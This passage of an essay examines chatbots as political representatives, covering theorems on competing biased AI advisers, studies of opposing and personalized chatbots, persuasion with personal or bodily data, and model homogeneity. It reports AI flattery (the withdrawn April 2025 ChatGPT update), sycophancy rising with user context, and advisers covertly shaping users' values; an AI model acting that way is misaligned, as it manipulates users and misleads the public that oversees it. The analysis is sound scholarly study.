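|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, u is Alice's, and ε is the largest error the condition allows. No single provider's utility has to resemble Alice's, as long as the providers' biases cancel out under some set of weights, which nobody needs to know. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each favouring one company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the systems' aims average out to the doctor's own aim of giving the best treatment.

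The woman's decision about her father is a small example. Suppose he needs a moderate amount of help, and the advisers can tell this from his medical records but she can't. The table gives the value of each option to her and to three possible advisers.

| | Family care alone | Paid carer at home | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Adviser owned by a home-care agency | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
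| Adviser owned by a large care-home chain | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Adviser owned by a small care-home chain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The agency's adviser overvalues a paid carer by 0.3 and undervalues a care home by the same amount. The large chain's adviser has the opposite bias. If these biases are the same whatever the father's condition, giving each adviser a weight of one half reproduces the woman's values exactly. If she can consult only the two care-home chains, no weighting reproduces her values. The best one puts all the weight on the small chain and is still off by 0.2 for two of the options.

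Suppose she is leaning towards a care home because she doesn't know how much help her father needs. The agency gains if she finds out, because she would then hire a carer, which is worth 0.9 to the agency instead of 0.2. So it has a reason to tell her, and the large chain can't prevent this by keeping quiet. If both advisers belong to care-home chains, neither gains by telling her, and her father goes into a care home.

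The general proof works in a similar way. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. If the switch would affect Alice in the same way whichever provider made it, then it would not raise any weighted average of the providers' utilities, and one such average is nearly Alice's own utility. The switch would therefore barely help Alice, so she already does about as well as she would with the aligned adviser. The approximation can be off by ε on each side of the comparison, so she falls short by at most 2ε. With the two care-home chains, 2ε is 0.4. Taking this case alone, the woman's best option is worth 0.6, so she is guaranteed only 0.2, which is less than her worst option is worth.

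In the simplest setting that Collina and colleagues study, an aligned adviser could lead Alice to her best action given everything she and the providers know. It then makes no difference who informs her, and they prove that her shortfall in any equilibrium is at most 2ε.

Another result covers a less calculating Alice. After every round she honestly reports what she thinks each option is worth, and at the end she chooses a little erratically, taking better options more often but not always. An aligned adviser now has to teach her only roughly what each option is worth. But the theorem also requires that her information largely overlap with the providers', and it adds further errors to the shortfall, which make the bound very loose. With three options and ε equal to zero, the bound guarantees her more than nothing only after more than 100 million billion rounds of conversation. Real conversations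 might settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

The remaining result uses a different game, in which Alice first evaluates every system, picks the one that would serve her best on average, and then uses only that one. Any provider can now get her to choose its system by offering what an aligned adviser would offer. Her shortfall is again at most 2ε, and the proof requires no assumption about how much an aligned adviser could teach her.

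This last version is closest to how a person or her employer signs up with one company, and it separates two benefits of rivalry that are easy to confuse. Competition from the other providers gets Alice good results from her chosen system, but she never hears an objection to anything it tells her. She could do well for years without testing any of its claims. That should satisfy someone who wants only good advice, but it falls short of Hayat's standard.

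### How well the condition fits real opinions

Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of imperfect models come close to a person's values. In one experiment, a language model told to judge like an everyday person stood in for the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred rephrasings of those instructions produced a hundred imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single copy. The reduction was about 71 per cent when the target was viewers' average film ratings instead. A simple average did badly in both cases, so it matters that the weights can be unequal.

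The test on survey data used real people's answers to Pew Research questions about subjects such as race, gender and climate, and the answers of nine language models. For each of four surveys, the researchers drew 50 respondents at random and weighted the models' answers to match each person's as closely as possible. The best non-negative combination of models consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

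That supports the idea that the products in a market can together match a person's outlook even if none does alone. But the test measured average error, while the condition limits the largest error across all actions and states. A combination of models could match most of a woman's opinions but be badly wrong about what children owe their parents, the one thing she is asking about.

The researchers also simulated simple versions of the game in which Alice picks one system, with up to six advisers. She always did at least as well as the theoretical guarantee, and in most cases going from one adviser to two improved her results significantly.

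Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that Alice draws the right conclusions from what she hears, and that providers reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler games. It also requires the providers' biases to differ. If every provider earns more when people spend longer talking to chatbots, that shared interest won't cancel out, and shared biases are more likely if the models are similar.

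### If the advisers change what the user wants

Alice's utility function stays the same throughout the game. Advisers can change her beliefs about the facts, such as how much help her father needs, but not how much she cares about his company or her own health. This simplification is reasonable for studying advice, but it causes problems if anyone uses the result to defend AI systems that shape values. Collina and colleagues don't use it that way or draw the following inference from their definition.

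In the earlier example, the two care-home chains' values differ from the woman's by at least 0.2. If, after many conversations, she came to value the options exactly as the small chain does, at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, the error would fall to zero. The market would then meet the theorem's condition only because her values had changed, since neither chain would have become less biased. The theorem would guarantee that she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, but an adviser aligned with her new values would recommend the care home, which is worse than a paid carer by her earlier values.

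In general, if a user's utility moves a fraction t of the way towards any weighted average of the providers' utilities, the error shrinks to at most (1 − t)ε, so moving her halfway at least halves it. If the condition held exactly at the start, as with the agency and the large chain, she could drift all the way to either adviser's values and the error would stay at zero. A regulator who measured only how well the market matched its users might see steady improvement while the providers were changing the users' values to suit themselves.

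A constructivist might find nothing wrong with the change if the woman had heard other views and could have refused. The theorem doesn't address this, because it takes her values as given and shows only that competition can make biased advisers serve them. Whether competition also makes it legitimate for advisers to shape her values depends on whether she hears them contest each other's claims.

Alice has some protection in the version where she picks one system in advance, because she can judge the providers by values they haven't yet influenced. She could turn down a system that would talk her out of something she wants to keep caring about, but only if she foresaw this during a trial. If she reconsiders a year later, she will judge by whatever values she has by then. The danger is partly hypothetical, because researchers have not yet shown that chatbots lastingly change what people care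 about.

### Chatbots that disagree with their users

Designers could instead build disagreement into the conversation. Several experiments published in 2026 tested chatbots that oppose their users. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own view against a chatbot that took the other side. Others had to argue against their own view, and a small comparison group wrote essays alone.

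People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. The standardised difference was 0.43, which researchers usually regard as small to medium. The chatbot group also reported more understanding of the other side's perspective (a difference of 0.74), but scored lower on support for democratic norms. Only 58 people wrote essays of either kind, so all three comparisons are imprecise.

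Zhu and colleagues count movement towards the other side as a success because they want to reduce polarization. For a constructivist, such movement is ambiguous, because a chatbot that objects is one more speaker that shapes the user. If she gives up her view because the chatbot writes faster and better than she does, she has exchanged one influence for another. Better evidence for such a chatbot would be that its users become better at spotting weak arguments on both sides, which a change of opinion can't establish.

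In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people to prepare for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. The opposing chatbot shifted opinions more, but participants trusted it less. People whose chatbot had reinforced their views later used more agreeable language with their human partner. The study is small, but it suggests that a chatbot can affect how its users deal with people who might otherwise have challenged them.

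An opponent may also have little effect if people expect her to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them. Neither its party nor its stance made a detectable difference to participants' own positions.

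Their feelings about the parties did change. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, those whose chatbot shared only their party felt less warmly towards that party, and the gap between their feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 7 per cent. Those whose chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them felt more warmly towards that party, and the gap narrowed by about 11 per cent. These effects had gone by a follow-up at least four weeks later, when the only remaining difference was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as further from their own position. Participants also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying.

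Opposing chatbots changed opinions in two of the studies but not in the third. One possible reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues allowed at most four exchanges and told the chatbot to stay civil, while people in the study by Zhu and colleagues had to construct counter-arguments. In one study people trusted an opposing chatbot less, and in another they enjoyed the experience less when their expectations were challenged. A developer competing for customers therefore has a reason to leave out an opposing chatbot, and users who can turn it off may do so.

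Each participant in these three studies talked with only one chatbot, so the studies don't show whether a rival speaker helps a user judge what she is told. Testing that would require two AI systems with opposing aims to compete in front of the same user.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study of 480 participants in Japan, comes nearest to including a rival speaker. One AI agent encouraged the participant to do something, and another, named Yuu, answered the persuader's latest message with a counter-argument, at least at some points. But the researchers wanted to induce conformity, not to have Yuu win the argument, and as the title indicates, people tended to follow when the AI was persuaded. Adding an objector can therefore make things worse, because a user who sees it give way may conclude that the objections have been answered. Song and colleagues also mention earlier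 research in which people tended to conform when several chatbots presented similar arguments.

### Who should supply the objections

The easiest fix would be to require an assistant to state the best objection to its own advice. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a related idea in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether doctors and hospitals should use AI, and in some groups a bot named Alex introduced arguments that nobody had raised. Participants in those groups expressed a wider range of arguments, even when the bot was labeled as an AI.

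Members of a group can take up or attack a new argument among themselves. A lone user can't, though she would at least know the argument existed. The greater problem is that the same system would choose both the advice and the objection. If Chong and Druckman are right about weak arguments, a feeble objection could make the advice more convincing. The objection could be feeble without anyone intending it, as in the feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, where GPT-4o defended the two sides unevenly.

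A separate model whose only task is to object would have no advice of its own to defend. The same developer would probably supply it, but it could still be a rival. In many countries the state pays both the prosecutor and the public defender, yet the defender is a real opponent because her duty is to her client and the prosecutor can't fire her for winning. Developers could similarly train models to oppose each other. In AI safety via debate, a proposal that Collina and colleagues compare with their own, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and each aims only to win. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Each system then has a reason to expose what the other leaves out, even if the same company trained both.

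That company would still decide which questions deserve a debate, what counts as winning and when the argument stops. Both models might miss the same things. Neither would be likely to raise the objection that suits the company least, such as that the user should rely on chatbots less and talk to her brother more. An objector that always makes a respectable case and then gives way would be the kind of staged pretence Disch rules out, even if everything it wrote were true.

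Outsiders could check whether the objector was weak if the developer published how often users changed their minds after hearing it, and on which subjects. A low figure wouldn't prove the objector was weak, because the original advice might have been good. But if an independent group could replace the objector with its own model, and users then disagreed with the advice far more, that would show the developer's version was weak.

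A competitor's model avoids most of these problems. Collina and colleagues suggest, as one strategy, that Alice put a question to every model, show the most promising answer to the others and ask them to criticise it. People can already do this by copying text between windows, but it takes effort just when they have a satisfactory answer. A regulator could require assistants to offer a button that sends an exchange, with the user's consent, to a rival model she has chosen. The rival's developer might gain a customer by catching a serious omission, which is roughly an opposition party's incentive. It might also invent disagreements to win business, as opposition parties sometimes do, and the user would have to learn to recognise that.

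For the woman with the ageing father, the button would be most useful when the assistant suggests that she has given too little weight to her own health, because she is then about to accept a description of herself. A competitor's model might reply that she has hardly mentioned what her father wants, or that she described some of their months together as happy. She could compare the two accounts that same evening, before she got used to the first. Both would be based on what she had typed, so she would still need to ask her brother and her father what the models had missed.

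## Influence tailored to each user in private

The woman's brother might ask the same assistant the same question and get different advice. The assistant has learned that she is exhausted, so it tells her that children don't have to sacrifice their health for their parents. It tells her brother, having learned that he is religious, that few things matter more than looking after a parent at home. Either answer could be sensible, but unless the siblings compare answers, neither will find out that the assistant supported both sides of their argument.

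Personalization of this kind looks like something politicians have always done, in which case it would not be a disanalogy at all.

### Politicians who change shape

A senator may present herself as a farmer's daughter at a county fair and as a former banker at a business lunch, and talk about different policies at each. Saward (2014), in *Shape-Shifting Representation*, points out that this is common, although theorists have mostly avoided the subject. He argues that it isn't undesirable in itself. This fits his account of representation, since each audience still receives a claim that it can accept or reject. Campaigns also use data to tailor adverts, so a young renter and a retired homeowner may see adverts from the same candidate that hardly overlap.

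Politicians who tell different audiences different things run a risk, because other people can compare the versions. In 2012 Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, told donors at a private fundraiser that 47 per cent of Americans depended on government and would never vote for him. Someone recorded him, a magazine published the recording, and he had to defend the remark publicly. Since 2018 Facebook has kept a public archive of the political adverts it carries, so a candidate's opponents can read adverts aimed at other voters. These checks are incomplete, and a recording depends on luck. Still, even a narrowly targeted advert has a fixed text that many people receive and a rival can quote.

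Only one person receives a chatbot's answer, and its wording depends on what that person typed and what the system has stored about them. Privacy alone would do limited harm, because if the assistant gave everyone much the same answer, a critic could learn what it had told another user by asking the same question. But when the answer also depends on the user's profile, the critic learns only what the assistant tells people with profiles like the critic's own, so people have no common text to argue about.

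Tailoring influence to each user in private threatens one condition of legitimacy, the opportunity to contest the claims that circulate. A rival can't answer a claim she has never seen, and nobody can accuse the assistant of inconsistency without transcripts from two users to compare. This problem is worse for a developer that says its model reflects the public's values. If the model praises home care to religious users and care homes to tired users, it has no single position for the public to accept or reject.

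### Changed opinions without a group

Disch's theory suggests a further loss. In *Making Constituencies*, she uses "constituency effects" to mean the power of representation to divide society into groups. Political scientists usually say that a party mobilizes voters when it knocks on their doors or phones them before an election. Disch thinks "targeting" is a better word, because this kind of contact assumes that the group already exists and only needs prompting to act. In her sense of the word, mobilization creates the group.

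Public claims can do this because people know that others have heard them too. When a senator says everyone who looks after an elderly parent deserves a tax credit, carers learn that there are many of them and that someone proposes to speak for them. They can then tell her together that they would rather have paid leave. The Paris workers Hayat describes could object as a group because the government had put their delegates in one room. If an official had instead visited each delegate at home, he might have persuaded some and annoyed others, but the delegates would have had no session to disrupt.

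An assistant works more like the official. Suppose that over a year it persuades 100,000 carers that they have given too little weight to their own health. They now share a view and its source without knowing it, and to each the view feels like a conclusion about her own life. Nobody has named the group or offered to lead it. A survey later finds that attitudes to elder care have changed, and politicians treat the result as public opinion. The change then affects policy, even though nobody made a claim that the public could dispute.

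This contrast can be overstated, because users do share their conversations with each other. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of its absurd flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. Strangers had recognised a common problem and objected to it together, so users can form a constituency even though their conversations are private.

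That case was easier to notice because the flattery was obvious and much the same for everyone. People are less willing to publish a conversation about whether to put their father in a care home, and a published conversation is weaker evidence if the system has a memory. Someone who tries the same question will get a different reply and can't tell whether the difference comes from the stored profile, the wording or the randomness in the model's output. The developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that the posted example isn't typical.

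### What tailoring adds to persuasion

So far the objection doesn't depend on tailored messages being more persuasive than untailored ones. Many people believe they are, and the best-known evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Each result below is relative to a human opponent without personal data.

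| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of personalization with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human. Isolating personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. Other researchers often read the figure as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does so, and describes a consensus that personalization plays a decisive role.

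The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that result because of a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, personal data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent (confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, p = 0.07). The experiment was too small to show whether personal data had no benefit or more than doubled the odds.

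Other studies have also had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a system that misreads its user may lose influence. In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

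Most of these models had only a few facts to work with, whereas an assistant with a memory may have years of conversations. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which tailoring to a user's characteristics, such as religious belief, changed opinions more than tailoring to the user's last reply. This result is a reason to test the idea on people. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to record which persuasive strategies worked and which concessions mattered for each persona it talks to, over conversations that span several years.

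The best evidence on chatbot memory comes from Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and the third's received nothing. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, and tailoring had no detectable effect on this increase.

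After the first day, people with tailored chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, with standardised differences of 0.35 for the memory group and 0.41 for the questionnaire group. The questionnaire group later caught up. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions for tailoring replies may have made the difference.

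The study tested relationship advice, not attempts to change people's politics or morals, so it doesn't rule out an effect on those. It does show that users can notice tailoring, since both groups rated their chatbots as clearly more personalized than the control group did. After five days, participants whose chatbot had a memory, or had no information about them, felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People who consult others less have fewer chances to learn what an assistant told them.

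An AI system can also tailor its arguments using information the user never typed. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to guess their state and adapt to it. Before participants knew this, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them, the difference fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance.

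Across the whole study, sensing moved people's attitudes 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position. The researchers found no clear evidence that disclosure changed this effect, but with 24 people they could easily have missed a change. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so the fall in ratings may partly reflect the order of the conversations. Still, the results raise the possibility that a warning makes people think less of a persuader without reducing its influence on them.

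One participant knew about the sensors and still said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Four researchers did better in a preliminary test, in which they judged sample replies without knowing how the model had produced them. When the model had both the bodily signals and the instruction to use them, the researchers recognised the adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements. They were looking for it, though, while the participant was defending an opinion.

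Tailoring may also reinforce what people already think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that in some models, memory profiles were associated with more agreement with the user, and more information about the user was associated with replies that mirrored her outlook. GPT 5.1 showed no such increase when it had context about the user. If the brother and sister used a model that does behave this way, each could finish the week surer of what they already thought.

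On present evidence, a few facts about a user add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, and nobody knows what years of memory would add. Tailoring damages legitimacy more by hiding the influence, chiefly from people other than the user, than by making it more persuasive. Even if tailored messages persuaded no better than standard ones, critics would still have no public message to quote. A leaked transcript might not reveal the tailoring either, because Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's arguments were very similar in length, tone and other measured features whether or not it had personal data.

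### Why tailored advice can serve users better

There is also a good argument on the other side. In the earlier model of competition, one user, Alice, chose among biased advisers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend it to many users who want different things. Each user picks a single provider, as Alice did in one version of her game. In the personalized version, each provider sets a separate conversation rule for each user, who sees only the rules offered to her. In the anonymous version, each provider sets one public rule for everyone.

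Their main result requires weak market alignment, which has two parts. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action. Each user's utility must then be close to a weighted combination of the terms that concern her, with no negative weights, much like the earlier convex hull condition applied to one user at a time. If both parts hold, then in every equilibrium of the personalized game user i can expect at least

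Bᵢ − 2ε_U − 2ε_P μᵢ

Here Bᵢ is what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser that knew only what those providers all know. The condition allows an error of ε_P in the part about providers and ε_U in the part about users. The number μᵢ grows when the providers whose terms make up her utility put little weight on her actions. So unless the providers' utilities separate exactly, the guarantee is weakest for the people who matter least to the companies.

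The proof works as it did for Alice, by checking whether a provider would gain from offering a user the rule an aligned adviser would use. It carries over to many users because nobody else would see an offer made to one user, so the provider's results with everyone else would stay the same. The provider would have to consider only what it gained or lost through that user.

This reasoning fails when one public rule applies to everyone. Collina and colleagues construct a counterexample, which can be illustrated by the woman and a neighbour each choosing among 20 care homes. Only one home is good, and only two AI advisers can identify it. The good home is worth 0.9 to each person, any other home is worth nothing, and choosing none is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.045 on average, so without help they both choose none. The first adviser's owner earns 1/3 if the woman chooses the good home,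 and 2/3 if the neighbour chooses none, perhaps because it then sells him care at home. The second adviser's owner earns 1/3 if the neighbour chooses the good home, and 2/3 if the woman chooses none.

| What the advisers do | Value to each user | Value to each adviser's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tells anybody | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| One tells everybody | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| Each tells only the user it profits from informing | 0.9 | 1/3 |

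If an adviser has to tell everyone or no one, breaking the silence halves its owner's earnings. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and both users stay at 0.1. If the advisers can tailor their answers, silence is no longer an equilibrium, because the first could raise its owner's earnings to 1 by telling only the woman, and the second has the same reason to tell the neighbour. Both users end up informed, and the owners earn less than if the advisers had all stayed silent.

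The public version can work, because if both advisers were already telling everybody, neither could gain by stopping alone. Collina and colleagues also prove that a single public rule serves every user well if providers can reveal everything they know and each provider's utility is roughly a weighted combination of its users' utilities. This condition on utilities is stronger than the earlier one. In their test on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors for the stronger condition were about 40 per cent larger than for the weaker one.

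For advice, this is a point in favour of tailoring. People need different things, and a company that must give everybody the same answer may prefer to give a less useful one. But the proof depends on no other user seeing what a provider offers the woman, and the objection is to that privacy. A user's utility in the model also depends only on her own action and the facts. The model leaves out the father's interest in the woman's decision, so in the model advice could serve each of them perfectly while telling them opposite things about what she owes him. Users' goals are also fixed, as in the earlier model, so the theorem can't justify advisers who change them.

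### Making tailored answers comparable

The simplest remedy is to show users what the system has stored about them. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT forms a memory when a user asks it to remember something or when it infers that a detail may be useful. OpenAI's rules forbid it to store sensitive information, such as religion or health, unless the user explicitly asks. If the woman could read her profile, she might find a note that she resents caring for her father and delete it. That would protect her against a false description of herself, but she still wouldn't know how the profile had changed a particular answer or what the assistant had said to her brother.

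Wei and colleagues propose an indicator that shows when a system is using bodily data, a log that outsiders can inspect, and a way to switch the adaptation off. They insist that switching it off should remove the instructions to adapt as well as the data. For memory, the off switch may be the most useful of the three. The woman could ask her question again and see what the assistant tells a stranger. If that answer gave more weight to her father, she would know that her profile had affected the first one, and she could decide whether it should have.

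Outsiders need to see answers given to more than one person, and they can get them by inventing users. An auditor writes a few hundred profiles, asks the model the same question under each, and compares the answers. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) used this method to test 15 models on their understanding of emotions, with and without a stored profile. It measured, among other things, the flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed when the model had the profile. An auditor could measure the same thing for questions about what children owe their parents. She would also need to repeat each question under the same profile, because a model's answers vary even when the profile stays the same.

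Such an audit can easily mislead, however. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of conveying a user's identity to a model. On a set of personal quarrels, the gap between the model's answers to men and to non-binary people was 0.071 on the study's scale when users stated their gender in the message. The gap was 0.017 when a conversation history written by humans conveyed gender, and almost zero when the cue was a name or a history written by a model. Auditors would therefore overestimate the tailoring that most users meet if they relied on explicit statements, and could miss it entirely if they relied on names. Invented profiles also lack the years of detail that a real memory contains. Auditors could fill some of that gap with conversations donated by users, as some researchers already do, though donors are unlikely to be typical.

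Audits could also restore some of what is missing on Disch's account. Suppose an auditor reports that the assistant tells daughters to accept more of the burden of care than sons in the same position. Women who had thought of their conversations as private would learn that they had something in common, and somebody could start a campaign in their name. The auditor would in effect be making a claim about who is affected. The women could dispute that claim too, and a rival auditor might group them by income instead. But this would happen only if someone thought to look, and months after the advice had influenced them.

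A more direct remedy would be to require the assistant to take the same stance on contested values with every user. It could still adapt to the father's illness, the woman's income or the language she prefers, but it would not change its view of what children owe their parents according to her religion or party. A developer could publish that view, or a commitment to set out both sides, and anyone could check the assistant's answers against it. Most of the benefit that Collina and colleagues identify would remain, because their users lack information about their own choices.

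The line between circumstances and values isn't always clear. If the woman asks what her church teaches about ageing parents, the assistant should tell her, and it should give a different answer to a Buddhist who asks what Buddhism teaches. Both answers describe a tradition, so they don't commit the assistant to different views. The case is harder when she says her faith matters to her and asks for advice. Good advice would take her faith into account. A workable rule might let the assistant reason from commitments she has stated in the conversation, but forbid it to infer them from a profile and adjust its advice without telling her.

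An assistant could also give everyone the same verdict but tailor its reasons. It might tell everybody that the decision is theirs, but dwell on exhaustion when talking to the sister and on gratitude when talking to the brother. Auditors would have to compare the considerations it raised as well as its conclusions. Even a rule that worked perfectly would have a drawback. An assistant that takes the same side with everybody is easier to catch than one that mirrors each user's outlook, but if its view is mistaken or slanted, it pushes all its users in the same direction. Mirroring at least leaves the disagreements in a society roughly where they were.

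## One model speaking to very many people

An assistant's slight leaning towards care homes would hardly matter if it advised only one family. But ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes the head of Google's parent company as saying that the Gemini app has also reached 1 billion users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives this as a monthly figure. Adding the two figures would not give the total number of users, because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

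Politicians have long spoken to large audiences. India's prime minister can address a country of more than 1.4 billion people, and his speech, like a model, is a single source. But the speech is public, so his opponents can answer it. To talk with voters privately, his party needs thousands of canvassers, and they don't all stick to the script. One dwells on pensions because she cares about them, and another hurries past a tax policy he finds embarrassing. Many of these quirks cancel out across the country.

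A model can reach as many people as a political leader, but it talks to each of them privately, as a canvasser does. If it tends to give a carer's health slightly more weight than the wishes of the father she looks after, it will do so wherever the question comes up, and each user will see only a sensible reply to her own circumstances. Tailoring replies to each user doesn't remove the problem, because the same model does the tailoring.

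Saward warns against the dominance of one source or type of claim, so the relevant condition for legitimacy here is variety. For an assistant that only advises, meeting this condition depends on whether users have anything different to compare the advice with.

### How independent speakers cancel out

Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of audience size from the effect of the number of sources. Suppose that every speaker, human or machine, has a bias on some question, meaning the average distance the speaker moves listeners on a scale from 0 to 100, whether or not the movement is a mistake. Biases vary between speakers, with an average of zero and a variance of T. The size of a typical bias is the standard deviation, which is the square root of T.

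Now let K speakers share an audience of N people equally. Each listener also reacts in her own way, which adds a random amount with variance S. If all these amounts are independent, the variance of the average shift across the audience is

T/K + S/N

As the audience grows, the second term vanishes because individual reactions cancel out. The first term doesn't depend on audience size and shrinks only if there are more speakers.

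If a typical bias is 1 point and a typical individual reaction is 10 points, individual reactions among a billion listeners move average opinion by only about 0.0003 points. A single model therefore moves the average by about 1 point in one direction or the other, while five hundred independent representatives would move it by about 0.045 points (1/√500).

A 1-point shift is trivial for any one user. But suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of the scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If everyone then shifted 1 point in the same direction, about 1.6 per cent of people would cross the midpoint, or 16 million in a billion. Far fewer people would be affected on elder care, since most users never ask about it, but the average shift among those who do would be the same.

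However, the figure for representatives is too low, because their biases are far from independent. Their parties choose candidates, hand out talking points and punish rebels. If the 500 belonged to two equal parties and only repeated the party line, they would amount to two speakers, and the typical shift would be 0.71 points, which isn't much better than with one model.

Parties do provide opposition. If one party tends to exaggerate whatever the other plays down, their biases cancel better than independent biases would, and perfectly opposed biases would leave the average unchanged. The parties might still drive their followers apart, which the average would not show.

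For speakers who resemble each other, let ρ be the correlation between any two speakers' biases. The first term then becomes

T(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The table shows the typical shift, in points, when a typical bias is 1 point.

| Correlation between speakers | 1 speaker | 5 speakers | 500 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

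If the correlation between speakers is 0.7, replacing five speakers with 500 barely reduces the typical shift. Unequal audiences also reduce the benefit of having more speakers. Three independent models with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of users would produce a typical shift of 0.68 points, about the same as two models with equal shares. The number of companies therefore matters less than how users are divided among them and how similar their models are.

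### Whether several companies' models count as many

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add little diversity.

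Any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common, so a similarity score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks beside the 0.11 or so for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Repeated answers from a single model passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

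Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are more repetitive than people.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. It uses 390 requests in 13 languages, with existing answers from about three volunteers per request and new answers from 23 models that anyone can download. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Consulting several models therefore recovers about half of the variety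 that a user loses by consulting one model instead of many people. Basque was the only language in which different models' answers varied more than people's.

The comparison between models is less secure than the one within models. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and length can affect similarity. Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison within models using shortened answers and other measures, and the gap remained, but they didn't run these checks on the comparison between models. They also didn't test the closed models that most people use.

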